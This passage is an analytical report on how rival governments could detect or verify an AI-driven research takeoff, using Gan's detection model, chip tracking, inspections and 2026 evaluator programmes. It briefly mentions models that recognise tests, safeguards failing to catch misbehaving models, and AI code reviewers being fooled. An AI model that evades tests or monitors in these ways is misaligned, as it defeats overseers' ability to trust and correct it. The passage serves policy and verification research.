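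| What the project does | First likely sign | Time from that sign to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a gigawatt site | Land clearing | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt |
| Opens the first part of a new site | Land clearing | 6 months at the fastest, often about 15 |
| Converts a factory | New cooling and power equipment | 4 months or less at the fastest |
| Puts more chips in a finished building | Chip purchases | About 3 months |
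| Improves software on installed chips | Possibly none | None |

The three months for chip purchases is the delay Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its use. All the building times come from American companies that were in a hurry but not hiding anything. Concealment would probably slow construction, but it would also delay the first sign.

Public analysts can make similar forecasts for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of computer power in November 2026 and projects 351 MW by the first quarter of 2028. This projection gives more than a year's notice of a doubling in power, although the estimate relies partly on Huawei's disclosures.

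If a takeoff needed a new gigawatt site, other states could see it coming at least a year ahead. But that warning period starts when the project decides to build, which may be long after AI has taken over its research. If a laboratory automated its research and began clearing land on the same day, Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that it would more likely than not make three years of progress before the site reached a gigawatt. Observers would see the cleared land almost at once, but it would look like ordinary growth. Construction gives the most useful warning if a shortage of experiments limits research early, because most of the takeoff then has to wait for the new site.

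### The chance of finding out in time

Evidence of a hidden software project might come from an intercepted message or an unhappy employee, on a date nobody could predict, rather than on a construction schedule. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, treats detection as a matter of chance in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper considers two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. One is six months behind and might secretly carry on. The leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

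In this model, investigators make m findings a month on average, and the chance of a finding is the same in every month, however long the project has been running. If the leader has w months in which a finding would still be useful, its chance of making one in time is

P = 1 − e^(−mw)

If findings arrive at a rate of m per month, the average wait for one is 1/m months. In Gan's main example m is 0.0319, so the average wait is about 31 months. The window, w, is 12 months, so the chance of a finding within it is 1 − e^(−mw) = 1 − e^(−0.383), or about 32%. Conversely, a 32% chance and an average wait of 31 months imply a window of 12 months.

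The chance that a warning arrives in time depends on the product of m, the rate of findings, and w, the length of the window. If the window shrinks to a quarter, findings have to come four times as fast to keep the same chance.

| Window | Average wait for a 32% chance | Average wait for a 50% chance | Average wait for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 31 months | 17 months | 5.2 months |
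| 6 months | 16 months | 8.7 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 months | 7.8 months | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |

For a 90% chance of a warning within a year, the average wait would have to be about five months, a sixth of the wait in Gan's example. For the same chance within three months, it would have to be about 40 days.

Gan's 12-month window is the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, not an estimate of how long a takeoff would last. But the formula applies to any deadline. If outsiders had four months to act against a software-only takeoff and found evidence at Gan's rate, they would have a 12% chance of finding it in time. If they also needed two months to confirm the evidence and respond, only two months would remain for detection, and the chance would fall to 6%. If confirmation and response took the full four months, no amount of monitoring would help.

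### Why a 32% chance can be enough

A one-in-three chance of detection sounds useless, but Gan asks whether it would deter a government from cheating, and that depends on what the government stands to gain and lose. In the example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and an open race at 1. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race. If P is the chance of that, cheating does not pay as long as

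P × 1 + (1 − P) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

A government would be put off cheating if the chance of failure, P, were at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. This threshold is fairly low because cheating would improve the outcome by only 0.7 if it worked but worsen it by 1.5 if it failed.

The argument depends on those payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. If a successful secret advance were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter a government would be 50%. If it were worth 10, the chance would have to be 83%, with an average wait of under seven months. The people most afraid of a takeoff tend to think the winner could dominate everyone else, which suggests a high value. A government that isn't deterred at the 32% threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. That may be tolerable for a trade agreement, but is much harder to accept when the rival might gain a decisive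 advantage.

The leader also has to be willing to respond to a warning. Gan's paper includes a more dangerous scenario, in which an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if the agreement is kept. In this scenario, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, since restarting would set off the race. The follower would know this, so the prospect of being caught would not deter it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race less deadly.

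### How growing compute shortens the window

Both countries keep adding chips during Gan's pause, although neither uses them to develop more capable AI. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The follower also learns from the leader's existing work, and that source of progress does not grow, so the window shrinks more slowly than research capacity grows.

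| Time since the pause began | Window | Average wait that still deters cheating | Chance of detection if monitoring stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 31 months | 32% |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months | 24% |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months | 17% |

After two years of the pause, the follower is as far behind as it was at the start, but the leader has less than half as much time to react. Discovering cheating ten months after it began would be early enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

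Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, the two sides stop being willing to pay for monitoring after 18.9 months, when the window falls to about 6.9 months. The agreement ends sooner if responding takes time. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement lasts 14.8 months, and if it needs two, 10.9 months. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would also last 10.9 months. These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, so only the direction of the effect applies to real governments.

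More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, and the time available depends on how large a lead would be decisive.

Gan may be too strict in counting the leader's position as lost once the follower passes it. In the main example, a leader that noticed nothing and paused for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, because it has far more research capacity. A follower could benefit only by using its temporary lead, for instance in a cyberattack.

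### When detection is uneven

Real evidence is unlikely to arrive at a steady rate or to be independent of earlier findings, as Gan's formula requires. Uneven timing is easier to handle, because P then depends on the total number of findings expected within the window. Suppose the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily to 0.064 a month after a year. The average rate over the year is the same as Gan's, so the chance of detection within 12 months is still 32%. But the chance within three months is only about 2%, compared with 9% at a constant rate. A software project might well follow this pattern, since its staff would have little to leak at first and its effects on the outside world would come late. A construction project would follow the opposite pattern, with conspicuous signs in the first weeks.

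Dependence between one month and the next is a more serious problem for the constant-rate formula. A project that has stayed secret for six months is probably well hidden, so it is more likely than average to stay secret for a seventh. Suppose half of all secret projects leave no usable evidence and the other half produce findings at twice Gan's rate. The chance of detection within a year is then 27%, not far below the formula's 32%. But if investigators quadruple their efforts, the formula gives 78% when the true chance is 48%. More monitoring could never raise that chance above 50%, because half the projects leave nothing usable to find.

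Deterrence is even weaker than these averages suggest. A government planning to cheat has a good idea of whether its own project would leave evidence. If it wouldn't, the average chance of detecting a secret project is irrelevant to that government. Monitoring would therefore be least likely to catch the states most tempted to cheat.

Dependence between findings can also help the investigators. After one credible leak, they know where to look, so a second and third finding may follow quickly and speed up confirmation. Gan's model has no confirmation stage, because every finding in it is true and both countries learn of it immediately. Most real warnings would be uncertain and secret, and many would be false alarms. A government would have to spend part of its warning time deciding whether to believe them, and perhaps more of it persuading allies without revealing its sources.

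Regular inspections also depart from the formula. An inspector who visits every six months and never misses a violation will catch any project that lasts longer than six months. If detections came at random, after an average wait of three months, a six-month project would still have a 14% chance of going undetected. But a government planning a three-month project could begin the day after the inspector left and finish before the next visit, so the same inspections would give no warning.

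## What could reassure a rival under each answer

A government with no takeoff under way has good reason to convince its rivals of that, because a rival that fears one may speed up its own research or attack the country's data centres, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The evidence the government would have to show depends on whether a takeoff needs new chips, can run on chips that outsiders already know about, or can run in small hidden sites.

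### Proof and evidence

To prove that a country has no takeoff under way, inspectors would have to check every place where one could happen, and missing a single unknown data centre would leave the proof incomplete. Weaker evidence can still be useful if it suggests that a takeoff is less likely, or shows that any takeoff would have to be slow, which would give the rival more warning time.

Suppose a rival puts the chance of a secret takeoff at 20% (the numbers here are invented). Inspectors visit every known data centre and find nothing. If a takeoff were happening in one of them, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing it.

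| Share of takeoffs that would run in hidden sites | Chance of a takeoff after a clean inspection | The same with perfect inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% |

If few takeoffs could be hidden, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that one is under way from one in five to about one in twenty. If half could be hidden, the estimate falls only to one in nine, even with inspectors who would detect all the others.

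### If a takeoff needs new chips

A rival could learn most of what it needs from chip deliveries and construction, without seeing any research. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building and halts production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. This is feasible because so few firms are involved; only three companies, for instance, make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would work today, though they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. They also think that no state could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips in the next few years.

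The system would show how much compute a country was adding, but not why. If two governments agreed on a ceiling for chip deliveries, exceeding it would be a clear warning, whether the chips were for customers or for AI researchers.

This would sacrifice fairly little secrecy, though companies would reveal their expansion plans and a list of sites would help anyone planning an attack. Armed forces would want an exemption for their own chips, which would leave a gap in coverage.

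China might find the system lopsided, since most of the firms with the records are in countries allied to the United States. Owners of smuggled chips would also have a reason not to declare them, and a stronger one if Washington tightens its export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

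### If it runs on chips outsiders already know about

A software-only takeoff might leave nothing to see from outside, but the research would still run on chips in known buildings. A government could reassure a rival by letting inspectors into those buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's inspectors would have constant physical access, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would switch those chips off and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The owner could therefore give a rival something close to proof that known chips are not being used, but it is much harder to reassure a rival while the chips keep working.

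One method is to rerun a sample of the work. The owner records the program, data and results for everything its chips do. Inspectors pick records at random, repeat the work on chips they trust and compare the results. If a share s of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If a tenth of the records are false, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1% are false, that chance falls to 18%, and raising it to 90% takes about 230 checks. Even 1% matters, because at a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents it amounts to 17,000, as many as a sizeable secret data centre would hold.

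A successful rerun shows that the declared program ran, but not whether it was serving a customer or doing AI research. To find that out, inspectors have to look at the research itself.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, June 2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms. Scher drew a larger set from precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works, then dropped the least promising. He grouped the rest by target and ranked the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits.

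| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Channels for whistleblowers | Hidden sites |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Known chips |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Known chips, and hidden projects that need to borrow them |
| Spread of AI systems and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Both |

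Five of the 28, including the whole last group, are not verification in the usual sense. Two others monitor chip design and chip factories, so they would matter mainly if a takeoff needed new hardware. Several of the rest are not ready for use, especially the checks on what chips are computing.

The checks differ a good deal in what they would show and what they would expose:

| Check | What it would show | What it could miss | Cost to secrecy |
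|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of power and memory use | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | The purpose of the work | Low |
| AI review of code and experiment logs | New training methods under test | Code kept on other systems | High if people read the code, lower if they see only the verdict |
| Automated screening of what models read and write | AI systems doing research | Research disguised as ordinary work | High, since it covers customers and perhaps military users |
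| Resident auditors | Daily practice and research priorities | Whatever staff conceal from them | High |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained jumps in capability | Models the developer withholds, or that recognise a test | Fairly low |

Resident auditors have a precedent in the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, and a rival would want some of the auditors to be its own people.

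Scher assumes an agreement that bans some research, which gives inspectors a fairly clear question to answer. Without a ban, a rival would have to judge how fast lawful research was going, which even METR, with Anthropic's help, could estimate only roughly.

The most informative evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure. thezvi points out that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks. A rival would need that analysis to judge whether Anthropic could keep accelerating without more chips.

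Automated review might protect some of these secrets. An AI system could read a company's code on the company's premises and report only whether the company broke the rules. The company would have to trust the system not to leak, and inspectors would have to trust that it saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Scher treats the inspectors' problem as unsolved.

A state's need for secrecy can make an agreement not worth keeping. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes only the direct cost of monitoring. Doubling that cost rules out cooperation from the start, while halving it extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8. A loss of secrecy that harmed a state as much as the cost of monitoring would therefore be enough to prevent an agreement. These figures depend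 on invented payoffs, but they suggest that better protection for secrets could help as much as cheaper inspections.

### If it can run in small hidden sites

Even complete access to known data centres would not fully reassure a rival if a state could run a takeoff somewhere else. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could both run AI researchers and test their ideas. Today a covert project also needs human experts. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for investigators to watch many of them. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips. Outsiders might miss a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and possibly a larger one if the state tried to hide it.

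The mechanisms that suit this case predate AI. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He also proposes international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so a right to inspect may be of little use if governments are reluctant to invoke it.

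Checks at known sites would also hinder a hidden project. A small secret team could develop a new training method but might need a large cluster to get its full benefit. If inspectors review every large training run for unfamiliar methods, the team can't use a known cluster without revealing what it has found. This would be a serious obstacle only if better algorithms depend on large runs. Chip tracking would help too, because the project could no longer add to its hidden stock of chips.

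A rival could also gain time. In Gan's scenario, a leading developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer uses half of its growing stock of chips for research, and progress rises with the square root of research compute. Suppose the developer starts with 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that a hidden project starts with equally good AI, uses all its chips for research, and gets no more chips or outside help. The table applies Gan's equation to the hidden project, with three values for the exponent on compute.

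| Hidden H100-equivalents | Exponent 0.5 (Gan's value) | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.7 years | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 24 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |

The exponent is an assumption, and stolen methods would shorten the times. But unless extra compute hardly matters, having to move a takeoff out of known data centres would slow it considerably. The claim that a software-only takeoff makes reassurance impossible is therefore too strong. Nobody could prove that no hidden project exists, but inspections could make a takeoff less likely and slower, and a rival with several extra years could be calmer.

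### What the steps of 2026 would tell a foreign government

Public appeals for restraint give outsiders nothing to check. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" could show a foreign government what its signatories were willing to say in public, but not how any company was using its chips. The same is true of the 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Less than eight weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of that acceleration came before the essay, so it is not evidence of bad faith, but a rival that relied on public statements would have misjudged Anthropic's pace.

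Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic said it could not publish everything the evaluators would see, because some of it, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. A foreign government trying to detect a takeoff would want that information.

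OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. All of this work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards catch them when they do not. The evaluators could do it perfectly without learning how fast OpenAI's research was progressing.

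Their access is also narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

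Control over publication matters even more to a foreign reader. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report a refusal to confirm (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), so readers would at least know where the gaps were.

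Foreign governments learned more about acceleration from METR's separate study of Anthropic, which was not part of the pledge, and from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so the statement is more credible than a press release. It would still do little to reassure a rival, because a secret state project would not publish such a filing, and a rival might doubt reassuring findings from evaluators the company had chosen.

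The September agreement between the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, which planned the next exchange for November. Bessent said in September he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. By the start of December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a November session.

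Nothing announced so far gives either country access to the other's laboratories or data. The incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and a takeoff that goes to plan would not count as an incident. But a government that saw something alarming could use the channel to ask about it, and a convincing answer might shorten the time it needs to confirm a warning. Shared testing methods could also become a basis for joint tests later. Foreign inspections look unlikely for now, because Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

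### Whether to arrange access before the dispute is settled

Governments that wait until researchers know whether a takeoff needs new chips might act too late, because the clearest evidence would be a takeoff itself. The tools for checking what chips compute need years of work, or at least a serious research effort, and interviews with human experts will reveal less as AI does more of the research. Chips that companies install before tracking begins are harder to find. The world's AI compute has been doubling about every nine months, so a nine-month delay would roughly double the amount that inspectors have to locate.

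The argument against granting access too early is that it gives away secrets for little benefit. If a takeoff turns out to need new hardware, counting chips would have been enough, and inspectors would have seen the code unnecessarily. A government can grant access later, but it cannot take back a training method that a rival has copied. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its cuts to METR's report. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, so leaks could matter a great deal. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not measurement.

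This is a good argument against opening up code and research plans now. It is much weaker against protected channels for whistleblowers or against chip tracking, which exposes little and would help in all three cases.

A sealed record could partly address both concerns. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, kept for later audit. The company would store its code and experiment logs privately and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the files. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the files' contents, but any change to them would produce a different fingerprint. If governments agreed on inspections two years later, inspectors could confirm that the company had not altered the files. They could not tell from the fingerprint whether the company had left something out, so they would also have to compare the logs with the power its chips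 had used.
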